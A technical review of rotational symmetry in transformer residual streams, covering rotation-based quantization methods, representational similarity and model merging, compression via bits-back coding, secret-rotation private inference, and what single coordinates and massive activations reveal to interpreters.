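Liu and colleagues measured the ratio of signal to rounding noise in each layer. Learning the rotations improved the ratio greatly in a few layers, barely changed it in most and made it worse in one. They suspect that training reduces error in the layers where it does the most damage, at the expense of the others. That would make sense, since all layers share R₁.

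A learned basis is no easier to interpret than a random one. SpinQuant rounds each token's activations with a single step size, so reordering the coordinates of the rotated stream would not change any activation's rounding error. Even when the rotation is optimal, rounding does not determine which direction becomes which coordinate.

### What later methods optimize

SpinQuant has to run the whole quantized model at every training step. Later methods use objectives that take less compute, each based on a different idea of what makes a vector easy to round.

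In December 2025, Gadhikar and colleagues introduced OptRot, which chooses the rotation without calibration text by minimizing the sum of the fourth powers of the rotated weights. Rotation preserves the sum of the squares, so the sum of the fourth powers is smallest when all the weights have equal magnitude. For example, rotating (5, 0) to (3.54, 3.54) reduces the sum of the fourth powers from 625 to about 313. This sum is a smooth substitute for the largest weight, which sets the rounding step.

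OptRot works well when only the weights are in four bits. For Llama-3.1 8B with GPTQ, the KL divergence from the original model's outputs was 0.087 with OptRot and 0.093 with either SpinQuant or QuaRot. SpinQuant learns its rotation with the weights unrounded, so it isn't surprising that it had no advantage here. But when the activations were in four bits too, OptRot did worse than SpinQuant and often worse than QuaRot. Gadhikar and colleagues suggest that flattening the weights makes the activations harder to round.

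Thrash, Abbasi and Kolouri (May 2026), in *ConQuR*, flatten the activations instead. They rescale each activation vector to length 1 and look for a rotation that brings it close to a corner of a hypercube, where every coordinate is 1/√d or −1/√d. The method alternates between two steps:

1. For the current rotation, take the nearest corner to each rotated vector, which has the same pattern of signs.
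2. For those corners, find the rotation that brings the vectors closest to them.

The second step is an orthogonal Procrustes problem, like the one in ProcrustesGPT, and has an exact solution that doesn't require gradients. If the rows of X are the rescaled vectors and the rows of Z are their corners, we factor ZᵀX as UΣVᵀ and set R = UVᵀ. Calibrating Llama-2 7B took 0.42 GPU-hours, compared with 32 for SpinQuant on the same type of GPU.

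The *ConQuR* comparison is also an independent check on SpinQuant. It reports average accuracy on nine tests, with weights, activations and cache quantized to four bits.

| Model | 16 bits | QuaRot | SpinQuant | ConQuR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 61.16 | 57.45 | 57.62 | 57.89 |
| Llama-2 13B | 64.28 | 62.16 | 61.62 | 62.24 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 61.43 | 55.75 | 55.43 | 55.77 |
| Llama-3 8B | 66.04 | 60.82 | 60.95 | 61.67 |
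| Llama-3 70B | 72.70 | 57.59 | 65.52 | 68.13 |

SpinQuant beats QuaRot by less than 0.2 points on two of the smaller models and loses to it on the other two. Learning the rotation makes a large difference only on Llama-3 70B, and for the smaller models a random Hadamard matrix seems to be nearly as good.

*PrismQuant* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) questions whether flattening is the right goal. Many quantizers divide each token's activations into groups, often of 128 numbers, and store a step size and an offset for each group. The step size then depends on the group's range, which is its largest value minus its smallest. The group (50.3, 49.9, 50.1, 50.0) has a range of 0.4, so dividing it into 15 steps makes each about 0.03. The group (50.3, −49.9, 50.1, −50.0) is just as flat in magnitude and as close to a corner of a hypercube, but its range is 100.3 and its step is 6.7,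 which wipes out the small differences.

PrismQuant therefore rotates the activations' strongest directions so that each adds the same amount to every number in one group, where the offset can absorb it. It finds these directions from the matrix C = Σ x xᵀ, which SliceGPT uses to find the weakest ones. A width of 4,096 has 32 groups of 128, so it can fit 32 directions. A classical theorem about eigenvectors shows that no rotation can put more squared length into patterns that are constant within each group, so the method needs no training.

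With everything in four bits, Llama-3.1 8B had a perplexity of 6.92 with PrismQuant and 7.21 with Hadamard matrices and the same groups, compared with 6.23 at full precision. Its average accuracy was nearly the same with both methods, at 65.43 for PrismQuant and 65.37 for Hadamard. The 70B model's accuracy improved more, from 71.36 with Hadamard to 72.46 with PrismQuant, close to the original model's 72.68. The paper also lists a perplexity of 7.51 for SpinQuant on the 8B model, but that figure comes from another publication. Since the Hadamard version also has a lower perplexity than SpinQuant, much of PrismQuant's lead over SpinQuant probably comes from the quantizer rather than the rotation.

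Other recent work tries to reduce the computation needed for calibration. *ThinQuant* (Makni, Lucas and Mazumder, 2026) learns the rotation from a small set of activation vectors, chosen using the outer boundary of the full set. On Llama-3 70B, it took under 12 minutes and reached a perplexity of 5.63, while DartQuant, an earlier method that makes activations more uniform, took 111 minutes and reached 7.55. *SpectrumQuant* (2026) computes its rotation directly from calibration statistics, as PrismQuant does.

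### Do rotations require a different architecture?

In *Astro*, Chen, Li and colleagues (February 2026) object that rotation methods change the model's architecture, which either slows the model down or requires special software. A GPU that generates text spends most of its time moving data, so an extra operation that needs little computation can still slow generation if it has to read the activations from memory and write them back. Folding the rotation into an earlier layer would avoid this, but the nonlinear function in a feed-forward block prevents it. So does RMSNorm, because its gain acts on each coordinate separately, and merging a rotation with it would turn a list of d numbers into a d × d matrix.

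The point about nonlinear functions is correct, and is why R₄ has to run separately. The point about RMSNorm does not apply to R₁ in an ordinary pre-norm model, because one folds the gain into the reading matrices before rotating. *Astro* acknowledges that this works mathematically but calls it a significant alteration of the architecture. That seems too strong, because the folded model has the same layers and matrix shapes as the original, with every gain set to 1, so software that runs the original can run it too. As Liu and colleagues point out, using only R₁ and R₂ means replacing the weights and nothing else. Scholten, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Denoising*, also note that such rotations leave the forward pass unchanged, though they tie the layers to one another.

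The run-time rotations, R₃ and R₄, slow inference slightly. On a laptop processor, they increased the time per token for Llama-3 8B from 58.9 to 63.9 milliseconds, compared with 177 for the 16-bit model. For Llama-3 70B on an H100 GPU, they added about 3%. Their benefit depends on the precision of the activations. With eight-bit activations and cache, Llama-2 7B scored 65.8 with or without them. With four bits, it scored 64.0 with them and 56.0 without.

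Astro quantizes only the weights, for which folded rotations are enough. OptRot kept its advantage over SpinQuant and QuaRot when Gadhikar and colleagues removed the run-time rotations. The stronger case for Astro is its accuracy at very low precision. It adjusts the weights slightly, shrinking the largest ones where they multiply large activations, while keeping each layer's output nearly the same. With two-bit weights, Llama-2 7B had a perplexity of 8.98 with Astro and 21.83 with SpinQuant. At four bits, both gave 5.56.

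The architectural objection does hold for models such as Gemma 2, whose output gains prevent R₁ from being folded completely into the weights.

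## Comparing two models whose coordinates may differ by a rotation

If a trained model's residual stream is rotated and the rotation is folded into the weights, the new model gives the same output as the original for every text. But comparing the two models coordinate by coordinate will show almost no similarity.

### A model and its rotated copy

We run the same n tokens through both models and stack the stream vectors at some layer as the rows of a matrix, X for the original and Y for the copy. Each stream vector x in the original becomes Rx in the copy, so Y = XQ with Q = Rᵀ.

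Suppose four tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The 2-by-2 rotation used so far turns them into (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Across the four tokens, the first coordinates of the original and the copy have a correlation of 0.71, and the second coordinates have a correlation of −0.71.

Wide models fare much worse. If the original's coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally, the correlation between its coordinate i and the copy's coordinate j is just the entry Q_ij, which is typically about 1/√d. At a width of 4,096 that is 0.016, and even the best match among the copy's 4,096 coordinates would reach only about 0.06. (Real streams have a few strong directions that spread into every coordinate of the copy, so the correlations would be higher, though still far from 1.)

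The dot products between tokens don't have this problem. They form the n × n Gram matrix XXᵀ, and

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

Any measure that depends only on the Gram matrix therefore treats a model and its rotated copy as identical. The best known is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). One first subtracts each column's mean over the tokens, then computes the Gram matrices K and L of the two models, and then

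CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, K and L. It ranges from 0 to 1. For the rotated copy, K = L, so CKA is exactly 1.

Procrustes alignment also finds the rotation. It starts from the product XᵀY and uses the same calculation as ConQuR's second step to find the orthogonal matrix Q that brings XQ closest to Y. In the example, XᵀX is 2I, so XᵀY is 2Q and the method returns Q exactly, with no remaining distance. With real data, we need at least d linearly independent token vectors, or some directions of Q are undetermined. Knowing Q lets us translate any direction found in one model into the other, which a CKA score doesn't.

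*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes some researchers' argument that similarity measures should ignore every invertible linear map, not just rotations, because the next linear layer could undo it. In a transformer, a normalization layer sits between the residual stream and that linear layer, so only rotations and changes of overall scale are harmless. Linear CKA ignores both. Because it subtracts column means, it also ignores a constant vector added to every token's stream, although this change would generally alter the model's output.

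A high CKA is weaker evidence that two models' residual streams are similar when a few directions hold most of the variance. If two models share one direction that holds 90% of the variance, and the other 10% is unrelated and spread over hundreds of directions, their CKA is still above 0.99.

### Folding and centring

Two of the steps that make a model rotatable can themselves upset the comparison.

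Folding a gain into the reading matrices doesn't change the stream, but it does change the output of the normalization layer. With a gain of (2, 1), the layer turns the four vectors above into (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1). After folding, it leaves them unchanged. CKA between the two sets of outputs is 0.86, although the two models compute the same function. Procrustes alignment can't remove this difference either, because a rotation can't stretch one axis. Anyone comparing normalized activations should first fold the gains in both models, or compare the streams instead.

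Converting a LayerNorm model to RMSNorm changes the stream, because it removes each token's mean over the coordinates. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24, but after centring they become (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), with a dot product of −0.5. The centring built into CKA does not remove this mean. As *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) explains, it sets the mean of each column to zero, which is an average over tokens. LayerNorm averages over the coordinates of one token, so a fair comparison of LayerNorm streams needs both kinds of centring.

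### Aligning two separately trained models

Two models trained from different random seeds are not exact rotated copies of each other, but they may be close. One way to test this is to average their weights, but averaging without first undoing the rotation fails even for a model and its own copy rotated by R. If one block writes a feature along the unit vector u and a later block reads it along u, the averaged model writes and reads along (u + Ru)/2. For a random R, u and Ru are nearly perpendicular, so the later block receives about half the signal (before normalization), plus interference from everything else in the stream.

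Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, rotate one model to match the other and then mix their weights in proportions λ and 1 − λ. They measure the loss barrier, which is the largest amount, over all λ, by which the mixed model's loss exceeds the average of the two original losses weighted in the same proportions. If the barrier is zero, the loss never rises above that weighted average anywhere on the straight line between the two sets of weights.

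They align three things:

- the residual stream, with one orthogonal matrix for the whole model
- the neurons of each feed-forward block, by reordering them
- the attention heads of each block, by reordering them too

The method finds the rotation in two stages. The first, weight matching, solves a Procrustes problem on the weights that read from or write to the residual stream, and it uses no data. Because the best rotation and the best neuron order depend on each other, the method alternates between solving for each, and the loss barrier stabilized after about five rounds. The second stage, learned matching, starts from that result and adjusts the alignment by gradient descent on the loss of the mixed model. Each step projects the matrix back to the nearest orthogonal one, so the second model's function stays the same.

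The tests used image classifiers with a width of 256 and small GPT-2 models with a width of 512, all with six layers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes.

| Alignment | Barrier, CIFAR-10 | Barrier, CIFAR-100 | Barrier, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, stream rotated | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
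| Learned, stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the method may rotate the stream or just reorder its coordinates. Allowing rotation removes the barrier for the image models and about three quarters of it for GPT-2. The language models still don't connect perfectly, since a barrier of 0.41 means a perplexity about 1.5 times that expected from the endpoints, assuming the loss is in nats.

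Reordering the coordinates failed to align the models, though it should have been enough if Adam's preference for the axes had put most features on single coordinates. This failure fits the finding by de Varda and colleagues that two models match far better after the best rotation than in their original coordinates.

Theus and colleagues also offer evidence that seems weaker. They take the rotation found by weight matching to be largely arbitrary because the angles of its eigenvalues are spread evenly around the circle. But a large random reordering of the coordinates also has eigenvalues spread almost evenly around the circle, so the eigenvalues, unlike the barriers, don't distinguish an arbitrary rotation from a reordering.

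The method also extends to models of different widths by using a rectangular matrix with orthonormal columns to embed the narrower stream in the wider one. Between image models of widths 256 and 512, the loss rose near the smaller model, but learned matching still found mixtures nearer the larger one with no barrier. All the experiments involve pairs of small models trained on the same task, so they don't show that two large language models would merge this well.

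A related method applies rotations within each attention head instead of rotating the residual stream. In *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use it to bring two models' weights closer before merging them. They rotate each head's queries and keys together, and likewise its values and the matching part of the output matrix, with separate rotations for each head. Because these rotations never pass through a normalization layer, they also work in post-norm models.

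### Counting the redundancy

A d × d rotation matrix has d² entries. Its columns must have length 1, which imposes d conditions, and each pair of columns must be perpendicular, which imposes another d(d − 1)/2. This leaves d(d − 1)/2 free parameters. At a width of 4,096 there are 8,386,560 of them, so a model of this width can vary in more than eight million independent ways without changing its outputs.

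The freedom to rotate the residual stream makes only 0.12% of the 6.74 billion parameters in Llama-2 7B redundant. The share is larger in models pruned with SliceGPT, whose extra matrices on the residual path let the stream have a different basis at every block, so each layer has two free rotations of its own.

He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato (2024), in *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs*, recover this space with a technique called bits-back coding. If a file has two equally good forms, the choice between them can carry one bit of other information. A rotation offers a much larger choice, so it can carry much more. For each free rotation, the encoder does the following:

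1. Bring the weights to a standard orientation, the one in which W_out W_outᵀ is diagonal for the writing matrix at that point.
2. Remove d(d − 1)/2 numbers from the part of the file already written, and construct a rotation from them.
3. Apply that rotation to the writing matrix and add the result to the file.

The decoder computes the rotation that returns the rotated matrix to its standard orientation, then recovers the missing numbers from that rotation. Eigenvectors have no fixed sign, so the encoder also stores d bits to specify the signs, where d is the width after slicing. Rotating 16-bit weights introduces rounding errors, so the encoder adds a short list of corrections for the values with the largest errors.

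For Llama-2 7B with 25% of its width removed, SliceGPT alone made the model 15.3% smaller, and bits-back coding raised this to 19.5%. Perplexity rose from 7.56 to 7.59. Across all the models and slicing levels tested, bits-back coding saved an additional 3% to 5% without retraining.

A formula in the paper predicts a saving of about 10%, while the actual saving was 4.2 percentage points. He and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the embedding and unembedding matrices, which the formula leaves out, but these hold only about 4% of the parameters in Llama-2 7B. A more important reason seems to be that the formula counts every feed-forward matrix as d × d, when in this model they are 2.7 times that size. By direct count, 64 rotations at a width of 3,072 have 302 million free parameters, or 4.5% of the original model, which is close to the actual saving.

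The paper also states that standard transformers lack these symmetries because of their residual connections. They lack a separate rotation for each block but still have one rotation shared by all blocks, which can be used to save only a little storage.

### What the outputs can reveal

Someone who can only query a model has no weights or activations to align. Because rotated copies answer every query identically, Carlini and colleagues concluded that even someone who sees the score for every token can't tell whether the unembedding matrix is W_U or W_U Rᵀ.

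Their proof assumes exact arithmetic. In practice, rotated copies round differently, and their four-bit versions can produce noticeably different outputs. The proof also assumes that the attacker knows nothing else about the parameters. An attacker who guessed that the model was trained with Adam could look for a basis in which the final vectors have outlier coordinates, and might identify a few of the original axes. Carlini and colleagues didn't try this, so it is speculation.

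A model's outputs do reveal the geometry that rotations preserve. RMSNorm without a gain places every final vector on a sphere, and the unembedding matrix (with the gain folded in) maps that sphere to an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid to the model's outputs determines the matrix up to a rotation, because rotating a sphere leaves it unchanged. For a model of width d, the fit requires solving for about d²/2 unknowns at once, or 2.1 million at a width of 2,048, which is why Carlini and colleagues demonstrated it only on a model with 14 million parameters. An outsider who managed the fit could calculate the dot product of any two final vectors, but not the value of any individual coordinate. With those dot products, they could compute the linear CKA between that layer and a layer of another model.

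The outputs also show which normalization layer a model uses. LayerNorm removes one direction, so the outputs of a LayerNorm model span d − 1 dimensions instead of d once the average output is subtracted. Carlini and colleagues found that one dimension was missing in OpenAI's ada and babbage and in open LayerNorm models, but not in models with RMSNorm.

### Secret rotations for private inference

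A secret rotation might hide a user's text from the company running the model, if nobody can read a rotated stream without knowing the rotation. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system, called ConjFormer. The user's computer keeps the embedding and unembedding matrices, and a server runs everything in between. Without the rotation, this offers little privacy, because the server's operator can match each vector it receives to the closest token in the public embedding table.

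In ConjFormer, the user fine-tunes a public model privately, then draws a secret rotation U, folds it into the weights and uploads the result. To process a text, the user's computer sends Ux in place of each embedding x, receives the rotated final vectors, and rotates them back. The user also hides the insides of the blocks by rotating the vectors within each attention head and shuffling the feed-forward neurons. In exact arithmetic, the results are the same as without the rotation.

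The design replaces every normalization layer with an RMSNorm that has a single gain shared by all coordinates. Models pre-trained this way had 0.1% to 2% higher perplexity than ordinary ones. After fine-tuning on medical abstracts, their perplexity ranged from 1% lower to 0.4% higher. The replacement seems unnecessary for inference in pre-norm models such as GPT-2 and Llama, since the user could fold the separate gains into the weights before rotating them.

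The rotation alone does not protect the text, because it preserves the length of every embedding and most tokens have embeddings of distinct length. Yukhimchuk and colleagues report that matching lengths against the public embedding table recovered nearly 100% of the tokens without private fine-tuning of the table, and none after it.

In the strongest attack they tested, the attacker tries to find U from the weights. Multiplying each block's key and query matrices as W_Kᵀ W_Q cancels the rotations inside the heads and leaves a matrix G that becomes UGUᵀ in the uploaded model. All blocks share U, so the attacker can combine their G matrices and search for the rotation that best maps the public matrices to the uploaded ones. The table shows how often the correct token was among the attacker's top guesses, after fine-tuning in both cases.

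| Model | No rotation, top 10 | Rotated, top 10 | No rotation, top 100 | Rotated, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 35.8% | 1.0% | 39.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 39.3% | 1.0% | 44.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 38.0% | 0.0% | 47.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8% | 1.3% | 19.0% | 2.0% |

These low rates depend on how far fine-tuning moves the weights from their public values. Yukhimchuk and colleagues chose a high learning rate for this reason, and a user whose fine-tuning moved the weights less would be easier to attack.

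The paper acknowledges that the method gives no cryptographic guarantee. The operator can still see everything a rotation preserves, including lengths, distances between vectors and attention scores. The paper also warns that reusing a key, or letting the operator learn some of the plain text, may allow stronger attacks than the ones it tested. Repeating tokens under the same key looks especially dangerous. In a model without learned position vectors, such as Llama, a given token always produces the same rotated embedding under a given key, so the text amounts to a substitution cipher with one symbol per token. An operator could count the symbols and use the statistics of ordinary language to decode them without finding U. The paper doesn't test this attack.

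*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes a scheme that draws a new secret matrix A for every batch to avoid reusing a key. It multiplies the hidden states X on the left, as AX, which mixes the tokens but not their coordinates. An untrusted processor can still do the large matrix products, since (AX)W = A(XW), while protected hardware removes A and handles most other operations. The dot products between tokens become AXXᵀAᵀ, so the scheme hides the Gram matrix XXᵀ, which a rotation of the stream would leave exposed.

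## What a single residual coordinate can tell an interpreter

Suppose a researcher notices that coordinate 138 of a model's residual stream is large whenever the text is in French, and concludes that coordinate 138 encodes French. If we rotate the stream and fold the rotation into the weights, we get a model with the same outputs for every text. But coordinate 138 of the new model is a mixture of all the old coordinates and probably has little to do with French. The researcher's conclusion therefore describes how one particular file stores the weights, rather than the function that both models compute.

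Part of the finding does carry over. Let e be the unit vector along axis 138, so that the coordinate's value is e · x. In the rotated copy the stream is Rx, and

(Re) · (Rx) = e · x

The component of the copy's stream along Re therefore tracks French exactly as coordinate 138 did in the original. Both models have the direction the researcher found to carry information about French, but whether that direction is a coordinate axis depends on the stored weights.

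The direction for French is enough to detect French or to push the model toward it. The coordinate axes would matter if they made such directions easier to find. If the axes were arbitrary, checking 4,096 coordinates one by one would be no better than checking 4,096 random perpendicular directions.

The stored model's coordinates are not quite arbitrary, because the stored model is the copy that training produced. Adam and the separate gains leave outlier dimensions along its axes, and de Varda and colleagues found that even without the extreme coordinates, the axes match other models slightly better than random directions do. A coordinate is therefore a reasonable place to start looking, but it is a weak guide because that advantage is small. Coordinates also matter when the stored weights are themselves the subject. For example, anyone rounding a model to four bits needs to know which coordinates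 are huge, because rounding acts on coordinates.

### Which methods rotate with the model

A method rotates with the model if applying it to a rotated copy of the model gives the rotated version of the original result. The first four methods below have this property, and the last three don't.

| Method | What it does | In a rotated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | predicts a label from w · x + b | Rw gives the same predictions |
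| Steering vector | adds a vector v to the stream | adding Rv has the same effect |
| Logit lens | applies the final normalization and the unembedding to an earlier layer's stream | same scores |
| Sparse autoencoder | rebuilds x from a few learned directions | rotated directions work equally well |
| Ranking of top coordinates | lists the coordinates with the largest values or probe weights | a different list |
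| Ablation of one coordinate | sets xᵢ to zero or to its mean | removes a different direction |
| Coordinate-wise sparsity | counts or penalizes non-zero coordinates | a different value |

A probe with w = (1, −1) gives −1 on x = (3, 4). The 2-by-2 rotation from earlier sections turns x into (4.95, −0.71) and w into (0, 1.41), and the probe still gives −1. But setting the first coordinate of x to zero has a different effect in the rotated copy. It leaves (0, 4) in the original and (0, −0.71) in the copy, which rotates back to (−0.5, 0.5). The sum of the absolute values of x's coordinates, a common measure of sparsity, is 7 in the original and 5.66 in the copy.

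Sparse autoencoders seem at first to belong with the methods that depend on the axes, since sparsity is their purpose. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, define theirs by

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e),  x̂ = W_d f + b_d

where f lists how active each learned feature is and the columns of W_d are the features' directions. Training minimizes the squared error of x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of f. If we replace x by Rx, W_e by W_e Rᵀ, W_d by R W_d and b_d by R b_d, then f stays the same and the error vector only rotates, so the loss doesn't change. The penalty makes the features sparse, not the coordinates of the stream.

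Bricken and colleagues applied this decomposition to the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, where the architecture does privilege the axes, but they note that it could also be used on the residual stream.

Small choices in how a probe is fitted can make it depend on the axes. Penalizing the sum of the absolute values of its weights does this, because the penalty favors directions that lie along few axes. Penalizing the sum of its squared weights doesn't, because that sum stays the same when the model is rotated. Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance before fitting a penalized probe also makes the result depend on the axes.

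### Probes and autoencoders trained with Adam

The table describes a method's best solution, which training may not reach. A logistic probe with a penalty on its squared weights has exactly one best weight vector w, so any optimizer that reaches it will find the same vector, rotated, in a rotated copy. If training stops early, Adam may leave the probe with weights that depend on the choice of axes.

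Autoencoders are more sensitive to the choice of basis because their loss has many local minima. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs with Adam, whose steps depend on the basis. They also drew the initial weights from a uniform distribution, which, unlike a Gaussian, changes under rotation. An autoencoder trained on Rx will therefore generally learn different features from one trained on x, even with the same data in the same order.

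This may not matter much, since autoencoders trained with different random seeds also differ. One could train several on x and several on Rx, rotate the second group's directions back, and match up the features. If autoencoders from different groups differ no more than those from the same group, the basis has no noticeable effect.

### Does the stream's additivity justify linear methods?

A method can transform correctly under rotation and still be misleading. People often defend steering vectors and the logit lens by pointing out that the residual stream is a sum, so what one block adds remains available to later ones. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in. The stream is a sum of block outputs, each with weight 1, but Hewitt points out that in a network without residual connections, each layer's vector is also a weighted sum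 of all the layer outputs so far, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest.

That comparison is slightly overstated. If we add v to a residual stream, it stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it, and later blocks can read it directly. In a network without residual connections, the next layer's output replaces the activations that contain v. But the note's main point still holds, because later blocks also respond to v, and the architecture doesn't limit how much.

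Hewitt also denies that blocks write linearly to the stream, arguing that a normalization layer follows the writing matrix. Designs such as OLMo 2 do have this layer. But in a plain pre-norm model, a feed-forward block's output is a linear function of its hidden neurons, though not of the stream it reads.

Hewitt accepts only the last step as linear, where projecting the normalized vector onto a token's row of the unembedding matrix gives exactly that token's score. Doing the same halfway through the model assumes that the remaining blocks won't change the result much, and that assumption needs testing. Hewitt allows that such methods often work, perhaps because residual connections make it easy to learn functions that tolerate additions, but argues that they should be judged by their results. An interpreter who replaces a coordinate with a direction therefore solves only the problem of the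 basis.

### Massive activations

The view that coordinates don't matter is hardest to defend for outlier values, because changing a handful of them can destroy a model's performance. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied massive activations, which are values above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median for their layer. In Llama-2 7B, they occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. A layer's stream for a short sentence has about 40,000 values, of which at most four are massive. The largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2.

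The coordinates of massive activations differ from the outlier dimensions that Dettmers and colleagues described, which are large on many tokens. Using that definition, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama-2 7B and 25 in Llama-2 13B, and none of them matched those coordinates.

They then changed the massive values once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual.

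| Change to the massive activations | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Perplexity is measured on WikiText, and accuracy is the mean score on five question-answering tests. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero had no effect.

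Replacing the two coordinates with constants does no harm, so they can't carry any information about the text that the model needs, though zeroing alone would suggest otherwise. Their values barely vary; over 100 texts, the larger one in the 7B model averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work like fixed bias terms. An interpreter who ablates a coordinate should therefore try both zero and the mean, because the coordinate may never be zero in practice.

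The normalization layers help explain why setting these two coordinates to zero is so destructive. In the 7B model, the first token's vector has 2,557 in one coordinate and −1,507 in the other, so its length is at least 2,968. RMSNorm rescales it to length 64, which turns the two large values into about 55 and −33 and shrinks a typical value of 0.2 to 0.004. Every later block therefore receives almost the same vector at this position, whatever the first token is. If the two large values are set to zero, normalization enlarges the small ones instead, and the blocks receive a vector unlike any they received at this position in training.

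Attention heads use this constant vector. Once the massive activations appear, most heads in Llama-2 7B direct most of their attention to the tokens that have them, known as attention sinks. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes the sinks' contribution as nearly identical for every token that attends to them, which amounts to adding a constant to the attention output. When Sun and colleagues trained models with an extra learned key and value in each head to supply such a constant, the models did not develop massive activations.

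Massive activations and attention sinks can still occur separately. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) removed massive activations by changing the normalization, and the attention sinks remained. They report that either can be suppressed without making the model worse. Conversely, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) notes that softmax-1 removes the sink but leaves massive activations in place. The GPT-2 experiments in *From Attention to Activation* support this only in part, since the large values that remained with softmax-1 look more like ordinary outlier dimensions than massive activations.

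### An axis or a direction near it?

In a rotated copy of Llama-2 7B, the large component of the first token would spread over all 4,096 coordinates, with a typical magnitude of about 46 in each. Setting one of them to zero would remove roughly 1/4,096 of the vector's squared length and probably have no noticeable effect. Ablating the copy's coordinates one by one would therefore reveal nothing unusual, although the copy depends on that component as much as the original does. Removing the component along the rotated direction would ruin the copy as much as zeroing the corresponding coordinate ruins the original.

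In the original, the two massive values have opposite signs and a nearly fixed ratio of about −1.7, so the important direction lies about 30 degrees from axis 1415 rather than along any axis. Axis 1415 accounts for 74% of their combined squared length. Treating the two coordinates as separate features would be misleading, since their magnitudes rise and fall together.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces the fixed ratio to a single mechanism. In Llama-2 7B, one early feed-forward block writes the massive values, and a late one writes their negatives and so cancels them. Both are gated blocks, and for the tokens concerned the gate's nonlinear function hardly changes its input. Each output coordinate is then a sum of products of two linear readings, and so a quadratic function of the normalized stream n. In the coordinates with massive values, one term dominates:

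output_k ≈ λ_k (s · n)²

The number λ_k differs between coordinates, but the direction s is nearly the same for all of them. When n points along s, all the massive values appear together, each in proportion to its λ_k.

We can read this as one direction that triggers the block and another that the block writes. The written vector is (s · n)² times the fixed vector λ, whose entries are the λ_k. In a rotated copy, s becomes Rs and λ becomes Rλ, and the mechanism works as before. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) similarly traces massive activations to the RMSNorm and feed-forward weights of a single layer. It also finds that the affected token's vector keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers.

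So the effect on the model comes from a direction, λ, and the axes matter only because nearly all of λ's length lies in two of its 4,096 coordinates. A random direction would never be so concentrated. Training produces this concentration and also determines which coordinates are involved, which vary with the random seed.

Single-coordinate ablations can also understate an effect that several coordinates share. In a partly trained Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues found that removing any one of the three largest coordinates lowered the share of attention going to the sink by only 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. This is unsurprising given normalization. If three coordinates are equally large and we delete one, the vector turns by 35 degrees and normalization restores its length, so most of the signal remains.

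McClendon and colleagues compared seeds and found that the sink forms on different coordinates in separate training runs. They say this confirms their inference that suppressing individual coordinates may fail because the sink will re-form on others. The comparison does not confirm this, because they did not test whether the sink would move to new coordinates within a run if the old ones were blocked.

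### A control with rotated copies and random directions

An interpreter can find out how much a result owes to the axes by repeating the measurement in other bases:

1. Fold the gains into the weights, and subtract each token's mean if the model uses LayerNorm.
2. Draw 99 random orthogonal matrices and repeat the whole measurement on each rotated stream, including any step that picks out the best coordinates.
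3. Repeat it on directions that carry as much of the stream as the coordinate does.
4. Repeat it on directions close to the axis, such as mixtures with one or two other large coordinates.

By chance, the stored axes would score higher than all 99 rotated versions 1 time in 100. The rotations should be fully random, because a Hadamard matrix spreads a single outlier more evenly than a typical random rotation does.

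There is usually no need to build the rotated models. Setting coordinate i of a rotated copy to zero has the same effect as removing the component along r = Rᵀeᵢ from the original stream, where eᵢ is the unit vector along axis i:

x → x − (r · x) r

For measurements of one coordinate at a time, using a rotated copy is therefore equivalent to using a random direction. Measurements that compare coordinates with each other, such as rankings and kurtosis, require a whole rotation. A model whose gains can't be folded has no exact rotated copies, but one can still remove random directions from it.

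Repeating the selection in step 2 is important because selecting the largest coordinates raises their share of the squared length, even for a random direction. At a width of 4,096, any 20 coordinates fixed in advance hold about 0.5% of a random direction's squared length, while the 20 largest hold about 5%. A probe whose top 20 coordinates hold 5% of its squared weight is therefore no evidence that the axes are special.

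| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
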